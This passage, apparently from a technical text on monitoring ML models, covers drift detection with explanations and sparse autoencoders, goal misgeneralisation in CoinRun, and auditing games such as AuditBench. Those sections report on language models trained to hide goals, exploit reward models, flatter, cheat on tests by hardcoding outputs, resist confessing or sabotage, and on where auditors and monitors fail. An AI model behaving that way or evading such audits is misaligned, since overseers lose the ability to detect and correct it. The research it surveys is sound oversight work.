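4. Read the AUC of g, preferably on lists that were not part of its own training. An AUC of about 0.5 means that there is no detectable shift. The higher the AUC, the more the model's use of its inputs has changed.
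5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, inspect g to find out which features drive the difference. Mougan and colleagues use a linear g, whose weights show this directly.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct answers. When the online shop opens its site in Spain, for instance, rain contributes to fewer recommendations there. The attributions for rain would then help g separate Spanish visitors from British ones, so g would give rain a large weight.

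### Three changes to a model with two features

A small example shows what each kind of monitor can detect. Let the model be f = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 4. Suppose the model starts out exactly right. In a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its deviation from its mean, so the attributions here are φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂.

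Suppose the two variances swap. The predictions had a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and now have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so their distribution is unchanged and a prediction monitor detects no drift. But the attributions change, because φ₁ now varies more than φ₂.

The choice of g determines whether the detector picks this up. Both attributions still have mean 0, so any weighted sum of them is symmetric around zero in both the old and the new data, and a linear g gets an AUC of exactly 0.5. The best possible g uses φ₁² − φ₂² and reaches an AUC of 0.8. Mougan and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the example by moving the means. Their x₁ lies between 0 and 1 in the old data and between 1 and 2 in the new data, and the ranges are reversed for x₂, so a linear g can separate the two sets perfectly.

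Suppose instead that the data include a third feature, x₃, which the model does not use, and that its average rises. An input monitor raises an alarm, but the attributions do not change because the Shapley value of x₃ remains zero. This depends on the model giving x₃ a weight of exactly zero, which fitted models rarely do. Also, some attribution methods fill in a missing feature with an estimate based on the others, and these methods can assign nonzero attributions to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

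Finally, suppose the true relation becomes x₁ − x₂ while the inputs stay the same. The model still predicts x₁ + x₂, so its error is 2x₂ and its mean squared error is 4 × 4 = 16. Always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of only 5. Yet the inputs, predictions and attributions have the same distributions as before.

| Change | Inputs | Predictions | Attributions | Mean squared error |
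|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of x₁ and x₂ swap | change | same | change | stays at 0 |
| Unused x₃ moves | change | same | same | stays at 0 |
| Truth becomes x₁ − x₂ | same | same | same | rises to 16 |

None of the monitors detects the only change that harms this model. Explanation shift shows that the model is using its inputs differently, which is a reason to worry because most models are reliable only on inputs like those in their training data. But it does not show that the model has become less accurate.

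### Why pure concept drift leaves explanations unchanged

The last row of the table is an instance of a general limit. Let E(f, x) be any explanation computed from the model f and an input x. In pure concept drift, P(y | x) changes, but P(x) and f do not. For any set A of possible explanations,

P_new(E(f, X) ∈ A) = P_new(X ∈ B) = P_old(X ∈ B) = P_old(E(f, X) ∈ A),

where B is the set of inputs whose explanations fall in A. The middle step holds because the inputs have the same distribution as before. Explanations therefore also have the same distribution as before, and even the best classifier has an AUC of 0.5. The correct answer y appears nowhere in the argument. The result applies equally to activations, sparse autoencoder features and the model's confidence, since all of these depend only on the model and its inputs.

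By the same reasoning, explanations of a fixed model can change only if the inputs do. An ideal input monitor with unlimited data would therefore detect every change that an explanation monitor detects. The reverse is not true, as the example of x₃ shows. Attributions filter out changes that make no difference to the model, which leaves people fewer to investigate. Prediction monitors detect less than explanation monitors. An input's Shapley values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so two inputs with different predictions must also have different explanations, as Mougan and colleagues prove.

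Concept drift rarely occurs without some change in the inputs. Mougan and colleagues give the example of what people bought before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Customers in a pandemic respond differently to the same offers, but they probably also visit at other times and search for other things, so a monitor may raise an alarm because the inputs changed. Such an alarm would coincide with the concept drift by luck, without measuring it. Mougan and colleagues accept earlier theorems that falling performance cannot in general be predicted from unlabelled data, and they offer their detector as a source of hints for engineers. A more direct remedy is to pay for correct answers on a small random sample. In the example above, a few dozen answers would be enough to reveal the error without explaining the model.

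### Comparisons with input and prediction monitors

To compare the detector with an input monitor, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 reference examples with two independent inputs and 50,000 new examples in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.2. Each input on its own had the same distribution in both sets. The correct answer was the product of the two inputs plus a little noise, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees. A standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution detected no change in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but it did detect a change in the attributions, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

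Monitoring attributions caught a change that monitors checking one input at a time missed, but other simple checks would have caught it too. The correlation between the two inputs would have revealed it at once, since a correlation of 0.2 is more than 30 standard errors from zero in samples of this size. Monitoring predictions would also have worked, because the average prediction rose from 0 to about 0.2. If a model computes x₁x₂ exactly, neither input makes any difference when the other is averaged out, so the Shapley values split the product equally and each attribution is x₁x₂/2. The attributions changed here because the predictions did.

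Mougan and colleagues also report that, on real data, explanation shift indicated changes in model behaviour better than existing methods did. Mougan Navarro likewise describes it as more sensitive in a thesis that includes American census data and a survey of software developers. A more sensitive monitor is useful if its alarms tend to precede a loss of accuracy, but the swapped variances show that one can occur without the other.

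### When the top features stay the same and accuracy falls

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested a simpler way of monitoring attributions. They ranked features by the average size of their Shapley values and checked whether the top of the ranking changed. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and boosted trees on four public datasets and a synthetic one. Then they added noise to the test inputs.

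The researchers ran three other monitors alongside the attributions. A domain classifier works like the explanation shift detector but learns to tell old inputs from new ones. A surrogate tree is a single decision tree trained to imitate the model. The researchers refitted it after adding the noise to see whether its most important features had changed. The third monitor estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with a probability of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right. If its typical probability falls to 0.6, the estimated accuracy falls to 60%.

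The table gives the results for random forests with ordinary Gaussian noise. The last two columns show how many of the five most important features were still in the top five afterwards.

| Data | AUC before | AUC after | Kept, by attribution | Kept, in surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 5 | 2 |
| German credit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 5 | 5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5 | 4 |
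| Communities and crime | 0.90 | 0.89 | 5 | 3 |
| Synthetic | 0.95 | 0.85 | 5 | 4 |

On the synthetic data, the top five attributions stayed the same while the model became much worse, so anyone relying on them would have missed the decline. On the other four datasets, the model declined little or not at all. Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable attributions are not evidence of a reliable model, and the synthetic data are enough to support this.

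Their case for the surrogate tree is weaker. The tree lost three of its top five features on the spending data, where the model performed as well as before, and only one on the synthetic data. Decision trees can also change considerably when refitted to a new sample, even without drift. The full framework raises an alarm if any of its monitors does, and it raised one in every experiment, including those in which the model's performance had not declined. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and suggest testing for them in future work.

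The domain classifier also detected the noise in the spending data, which was correct about the inputs but of little use as a warning about performance. The confidence-based estimate, which needs no access to the model's internals, did better. It stayed level for the spending data and raised an alarm for the crime data under a stronger kind of noise, when the forest's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Attributions also changed in that case, and only one of the top three features stayed in the top three.

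Zafar and colleagues also studied a real change by training models on household spending from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The forest's AUC fell by about 0.01, and its top five attributions stayed the same. The boosted trees' AUC fell by about 0.03, and one of their top five attributions changed.

This study does not test the detector of Mougan and colleagues, which uses the whole distribution of attributions. Ranking features by average attribution size discards most of the information in that distribution. For example, the ranking would stay the same if every attribution doubled. When the variances swap in the two-feature model, x₁ and x₂ change places in the ranking, but the set of top two features stays the same.

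Drift can also harm one group more than another. Zafar and colleagues changed the values for age and race in the COMPAS data, which come from American criminal justice. The false positive rate, or the share of non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend, rose from 37.8% to 70.4% for the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% for the privileged group. Age was never among the top five attributions, so monitoring only those five did not reveal the drift.

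Tracking the share of each group that the model labels as likely to reoffend would have been more useful here than any explanation. Unlike the false positive rate, this share can be measured without knowing who reoffended. It must have risen steeply in the protected group, because accuracy there fell by only four percentage points while false positives nearly doubled.

### Unfamiliar images and text

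Attributions are less useful for monitoring networks that process pixels or characters, because the role of a single pixel differs from one image to the next. Researchers have therefore monitored the activations instead, using a sparse autoencoder that learns to describe the activations from familiar inputs as combinations of features. An unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input may activate an unusual combination of features or too many features, or it may leave a large part of the activations undescribed.

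Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for unusual combinations in image classifiers. They train one autoencoder for each of several layers and record the average features of every class in the training data. When a new image arrives, the classifier assigns it to some class c. The method then measures how closely the image's features z resemble the average μ for that class, and takes the mean over the set of layers L:

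S(x) = (1/|L|) Σₗ (zₗ · μ_c,ₗ) / (‖zₗ‖ ‖μ_c,ₗ‖)

If the classifier labels an image as a dog but the image's features do not resemble those of other dogs, the image gets a low score. The method flags images that score below a chosen threshold as unfamiliar.

For text, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine rare features and poor reconstruction in what they call an energy score:

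F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Again, x is the activations and x̂ is their reconstruction. s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples where that feature is active. A feature active on half of the training examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1% of them adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

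It is hard to find text that is new to a language model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, only on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They then added typos to the stories. The average score was 528 on the original stories and 569 when half the words had a typo. Shakespeare scored 600 and more modern poetry 558.

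Both teams compared their scores with established methods that use no autoencoder. The strongest of these for text, and also for one of the two image classifiers, was the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance between an input's activations x and the average activations μ of familiar data, measured relative to how much those activations normally vary:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The method is white-box, like the autoencoder methods, but it produces no features for people to label.

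| Task | AUC with sparse autoencoder | AUC of best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images, vision transformer | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| Unfamiliar images, ResNet-50 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Stories with typos in 20% of words | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Stories with typos in 80% of words | 0.999 | 0.982 |

The autoencoders performed better each time, though only slightly on the older ResNet-50 network. The image figures are averages over eight collections, including easy ones such as handwritten digits. On images chosen for their similarity to the training classes, Karmacharya and colleagues' method reached 0.643 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.725 for a method that uses only the network's highest output score. Some of the advantage on other images may come from using several layers rather than from the autoencoders, because an existing nearest-neighbour method also improved when the researchers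 gave it the same layers.

For text, the black-box alternative was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It scored 0.573 on stories with typos in 20% of words, hardly better than guessing.

An AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but engineers have to pick one. With typos in 80% of words, a threshold one standard deviation above the average score for normal stories caught every altered story but also flagged 14.8% of normal ones. A threshold of two standard deviations cut false alarms to 2.3% and still caught 99.8% of the altered stories, but at three it caught only 88.6%. Milder changes would make the trade-off worse, and Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the change, which engineers usually don't know in advance.

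Typos also reduce the accuracy of much larger models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.7% of the questions in a standard knowledge test correctly, but only 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. The number of active features rose with the number of typos. This makes the number of active features a plausible sign of where the model stops generalising, although it does not show that the number predicts which questions the model will get wrong.

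The energy score can also help people choose which data to retrain on. When Suresh and colleagues retrained the small model on the highest-scoring tenth of the altered stories, its final error was 2.9% lower than when they used the lowest-scoring tenth. The difference was 1.6% when they chose stories by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% when they chose by entropy.

These benefits come from access to the model's internals, not from anyone understanding the model. Suresh and colleagues point out that their score does not require any single feature to be interpretable. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points gave nearly the same results, even though they learn different features.

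Understanding what a model's features represent could help an engineer work out what has changed after an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had an AI model label each feature from the images that activate it most. The labels of the activated features fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones. Some kinds of image corruption were easiest to detect in earlier layers, which could help an engineer tell a dirty lens from a new kind of object. However, an AI model also judged whether the labels fitted, and the experiment did not test whether engineers could find the cause of a fault.

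### Sparse features also change with the presentation of a request

A monitor of sparse features could raise many false alarms if the features respond to how people present a request as well as to what they ask. Mei and Ma (2026) measured this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 1,000 prompts and 27 autoencoders from eight language models. They added irrelevant context to each request, put it in a different format, or made small edits to its wording and punctuation, without changing what it asked. They then looked for features that repeatedly changed in the same direction.

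In all 27 autoencoders, added context and new formats changed the features more than small edits did. The changes were also systematic. On new variants of a prompt, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool. So if a company puts its customers' questions into a new template, many features may shift together even though the questions are the same as before. Averaging over more requests would not remove an alarm caused by this shift.

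Mei and Ma also trained linear probes on the features to recognise harmful requests. The AUC of these probes stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions flipped, which an engineer who tracked only the AUC would have missed. Cases whose original score was close to the threshold were most at risk. Ranking cases by distance from the threshold alone predicted repeated errors with an AUC of 0.86 for one model and 0.90 for the other. Adding the changes in about 20 selected features raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.96. However, this calculation used the correct labels, so it suits audits better than live monitoring.

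Mei and Ma's main comparisons are between ways of choosing sparse features, so they do not show whether raw activations, or a plain word count, would be any steadier when a request arrives in a new format. Alarms of this kind may also be correct. Like a new template, a typo leaves the meaning of a question intact, but typos in 5% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. To find out whether a new template is harmless, engineers have to check the model's answers to some requests that use it.

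## Finding goals that differ from the ones intended

Drift monitors compare a model's recent inputs or activations with earlier ones, so they cannot reveal a goal that was wrong from the start. In the online shop, the mistake was in the training objective, which rewarded clicks when the owner wanted satisfied customers. But a model can also learn the wrong goal from the right objective, if another goal would have earned the same reward throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to reward.

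### Why behaviour in training cannot separate two goals

Suppose an observer wants to infer an agent's goal from its path τ, meaning the sequence of situations it was in and the actions it took. For a possible goal R, Bayes' rule gives

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is how probable the observer considered the goal beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take this path. To compare the intended goal R with a rival R′, divide one result by the other:

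η(R | τ) / η(R′ | τ) = [p(τ | R) / p(τ | R′)] · [η(R) / η(R′)]

If both goals assign the same reward to every path possible in training, an agent has no reason to behave differently under one than under the other. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and an observer who starts at even odds will still be there after watching a million levels of a game. A new situation in which the goals conflict can quickly show which is more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would take the observed path 5% of the time if it were pursuing R and 50% of the time if it were pursuing R′. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of R′, and a second such observation raises them to 100 to 1.

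Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still acts competently. Their formal test compares two probabilities for the agent's path in the new situation. The first is an average over agents pursuing every possible goal, and the second is an average over "devices", which follow fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of them. A failure is goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first probability is larger on average. The team calculated both probabilities in a 20-by-20 grid. An agent that always walked to where the goal had been during training was classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For an agent that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route, that probability was only 0.07. These calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments, so in their other experiments the researchers inferred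 the goal from behaviour less formally.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level.

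This test required no access to the inside of the network, but interpreting its results requires a baseline. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

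A further behavioural test helped show whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

More varied training also fixed the problem without anyone understanding the network. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the last fifth of each level were enough to train an agent that could find coins anywhere. Some tasks need more variation. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese within a region around the top right corner, and the agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

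Moving the coin worked because someone suspected that position mattered, could build levels to test this, and lost nothing when the agent failed. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training in mazes with few keys, it was put in mazes with many and went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Here too, someone had to think of changing the ratio of keys to chests. A general-purpose language model could have learned any of a vast number of goals, and some might differ from the intended one only in situations that nobody can safely set up. A model that conceals its goal may also behave normally in the tests people do think of. Looking inside the model would be most valuable in these cases.

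### An earlier inspection of a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already looked inside a CoinRun agent. Its network output a probability for each action (the policy) and an estimate of future reward (the value function). The coin was the only source of reward, so the value function roughly estimated the chance of finishing the level.

The researchers compressed the activations of a middle layer into a small number of features and labelled each feature by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws, among other things. They then used feature attribution to see how much each feature raised or lowered the value.

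This analysis explained some of the network's errors. In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. The team also checked the buzzsaw label by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. However, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the game made them invisible, so the edit must have left the network with other ways of detecting them.

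A reader of this analysis could reasonably have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin. But when other researchers later moved the coin, the same agent ran past it. The inspection had used ordinary levels, where the coin was always at the end, so its results were as ambiguous as watching the agent play. The original team had made the agent blind only to hazards. Blinding it to coins might have revealed the mistake, because an agent that just runs right would have finished its levels as before.

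The value function was also a misleading guide to the agent's goal, because the policy chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the values their own network gave 950 images with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The value was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, which suggested that the wall was its goal, yet the agent ran through the wall when it could. Heatmaps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered a little. Moving the coin gave a much clearer answer than any of these methods.

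### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden goal in a language model. They used an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a fault and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know the fault, they can tell which teams succeed.

The fault involved reward models, which are networks that learn from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. Companies use their scores to train language models. Reward models make systematic errors, which a language model can learn to exploit. For instance, if a reward model gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, a language model might start adding chocolate to recipes where nobody wants it. Anthropic trained the model in the game to exploit such errors and to hide this. The company has since released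 an open copy, built on the public model Llama 3.3 70B, together with the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. This shows that people can uncover a goal they were not told about. But four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. The paper also mentions a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, though this does not show that access to the models' internals would have been enough.

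### Auditing agents

AI systems can play the same auditing game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last one. Anthropic therefore built an investigator agent, a language model that can chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the investigator used interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

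The investigator solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often fixated on its first hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, any four would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many runs therefore seems to have left some correct findings unused, perhaps because nothing marks a finding as correct.

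Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. This is some of the best evidence that white-box methods help find hidden goals, but it comes from a single audited model. The researchers also used the game both to develop the investigator and to test it, so the success rate may not carry over to other models. The investigator sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so its results are an imperfect guide to which tools would help people.

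Two other agents tested models' behaviour. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours. People still had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

### AuditBench

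AuditBench, released in March 2026, extends this approach from one model to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 fictional documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked about their behaviour, models trained on documents initially described it in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. Further training,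 in a weaker and a stronger version, made models much less likely to describe the behaviour. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of this further training give the 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, because an auditor of a real model would have to find out which guess was right.

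The auditor could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. The black-box tools included these:

- **Prefilling:** the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues it.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the next message as if it were the user.
- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of plain text outside any chat.
- **Petri:** the auditor can read the most suspicious of about 318 test conversations that another program has already held with the model.

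The researchers also made versions of the first three tools in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the auditor reads all the results.

The five white-box tools worked on activations. One listed sparse autoencoder features active while the model answered general questions. The logit lens showed which words a middle layer would produce if the network stopped there. An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret activations, described them in words. The other two tools steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it wrote. The researchers derived one vector from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between answers whose openings invite a confession and those with ordinary openings.

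| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped on one group of easier models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across the five tools. On models trained on demonstrations, success was 34.4% with white-box tools and 33.5% without them. On models given the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best white-box tools, while sparse autoencoders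 and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

The best black-box tool, text completion with a helper model, reached 86.6% on the group where white-box tools did best. But its advantage also depended on how the researchers had made the models. It did well on both groups trained on documents, and its overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the other 28 models. A model trained on documents about its own hidden behaviour may well reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, which makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. On the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

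Some tools had large effects on particular models that the averages don't show. On an easier model that was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, the auditor succeeded in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about that subject, and it then succeeded in eight. Interpretability provided a useful lead here, but the activation oracle led to 14 successes, and prefilling and text completion with a helper model led to 15 each.

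None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper model worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then checked how the model treated them.

### Why useful evidence did not always lead to an answer

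Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an auditor. They gave each tool's output to an AI judge that already knew the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on this measure but did not help the auditor. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

First, the auditor underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the helper model, which generated many varied prompts on its own, made such a difference.

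Second, misleading output distracted the auditor from methods that would have worked. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated. Petri's standard test conversations mostly concern dramatic situations such as sabotage. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and many tested ideas unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation.

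Third, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue to someone who knows the answer, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The same thing happened with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

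Part of the gap may therefore come from the auditor rather than the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents become more capable. Because of the gap, developers who want to establish an interpretability tool's value need to compare how often an auditor finds the answer with and without it, rather than only show that its output contains the right information.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

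The CoinRun agent learned to run right without anyone intending it, whereas researchers directly trained AuditBench's behaviours into its models. This direct training could make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually over all of training might leave no such trace.

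Planting a behaviour can also cause accidental changes. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the examples in the stronger training against confession mistakenly taught the models to write users' messages, so some models ended their answers with an invented reply from the user. The worst model did this in 66.3% of its responses to a set of test prompts. Correcting the data and retraining the models reduced that figure to 0.6%, and the researchers then repeated the experiments.

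In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace studied how much such side effects matter. They argue that a good model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it, should show the planted behaviour but otherwise keep the original model's knowledge, conversational ability, style of reasoning and activations. They re-examined 80 published models that decide whether to buy a car by following a hidden rule. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 46.7% of its score for natural written reasoning. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of only on examples to imitate, recovered much of what they had lost.

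Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to make planted models more natural, which is to average their weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the weights after the behaviour was planted, and q is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the planted behaviour about as frequent, but at 0.6 and below it became too rare. Moving the weights towards the original also restored medical accuracy and made the model's reasoning more natural.

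The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, giving young patients aggressive treatment, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models. For each model, it started with ten answers to questions in which the bias was present. It could then send its own prompts before describing the bias it suspected. A judge scored this description from 1 to 5.

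How much white-box tools helped auditors depended on the bias, and they did not reliably help with the biases auditors found hardest. Sparse autoencoder features, steering towards honesty and the Jacobian lens (which reads likely words from activations, much as the logit lens does) all helped with race, the bias that auditors recovered best overall. Auditors had the most trouble with age, where steering lowered the score by 0.21.

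Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning openly used the patient's race, gender or age (a correlation of 0.79). In these cases, an auditor could find the bias by asking the model to reason step by step and reading its reasoning. A bias that never appears in the written reasoning is a better test of whether examining the model's internals adds anything to a black-box audit.

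There was no simple relationship between how natural a model was and how easily auditors could find its bias. Among models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more bias-related words in those with better medical accuracy, but among models with the gender bias, it revealed fewer in those with better conversational ability. Wang and colleagues present these as correlations and do not claim to prove that damage to the models caused the differences. Still, the results provide no single correction for converting a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours.

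### Audits of models before release

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other faults before releasing it in 2025. An Anthropic agent that talks to the model and looks for anything worrying found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card, the company's published report of its safety tests. They included a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a state of "spiritual bliss". Because the evidence came from conversations, finding it did not require access to the model's internals.

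Anthropic reports that the investigator with interpretability tools also found notable behaviours in real-world audits. To learn what those tools contributed, the company would have to compare these audits with audits the same investigator does with only black-box tools. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so the comparison could show that one method found more than the other, but not how much both had missed.

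Planted faults can at least test a company's auditing procedure. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues applied Anthropic's procedure to five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would have picked the right three one time in ten. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this result does not show that the procedure would catch a model with a hidden goal.

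## Monitoring a language model's internal states and reasoning in use

Auditors can hold only a limited number of conversations with a model before its release. Once it is in public use, it may handle millions of requests, and some will be unlike anything the auditors tried. That is too much text for people to read, so developers run monitors, automated systems that score every request or answer and flag the few that deserve a closer look. If the monitors flag the right cases, a person can supervise a million requests by reading about a hundred of them.

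A monitor can examine a model's activations, its messages and actions, or the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Text monitors don't use the model's internals, so they are the baseline that activation monitors have to improve on.

### From activations to an alert

Suppose the online shop has added a chatbot, and a few visitors ask it for help breaking into other people's accounts. An engineer labels a collection of such requests and ordinary ones and trains a linear probe on the chatbot's activations. In use, the probe works in four steps:

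1. The chatbot reads a request as n tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token j, the probe takes the activations xⱼ from a middle layer.
2. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score of w · xⱼ.
3. It averages these scores and adds a constant b, so the total is s = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ + b. It then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).
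4. If this number is above a threshold τ, the system raises an alert. It can then block the answer or send the request for a second check.

If each token has two activations, weighted 1.5 and 0.5, a token with activations of 2 and −1 scores (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = 2.5. If the average score across the whole request is also 2.5 and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. This would produce an alert at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

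Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read every request could double the cost of running the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model computes anyway, and theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. Like the scores for unfamiliar text, probes work without anyone having to understand the model.

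### Why most alerts are false

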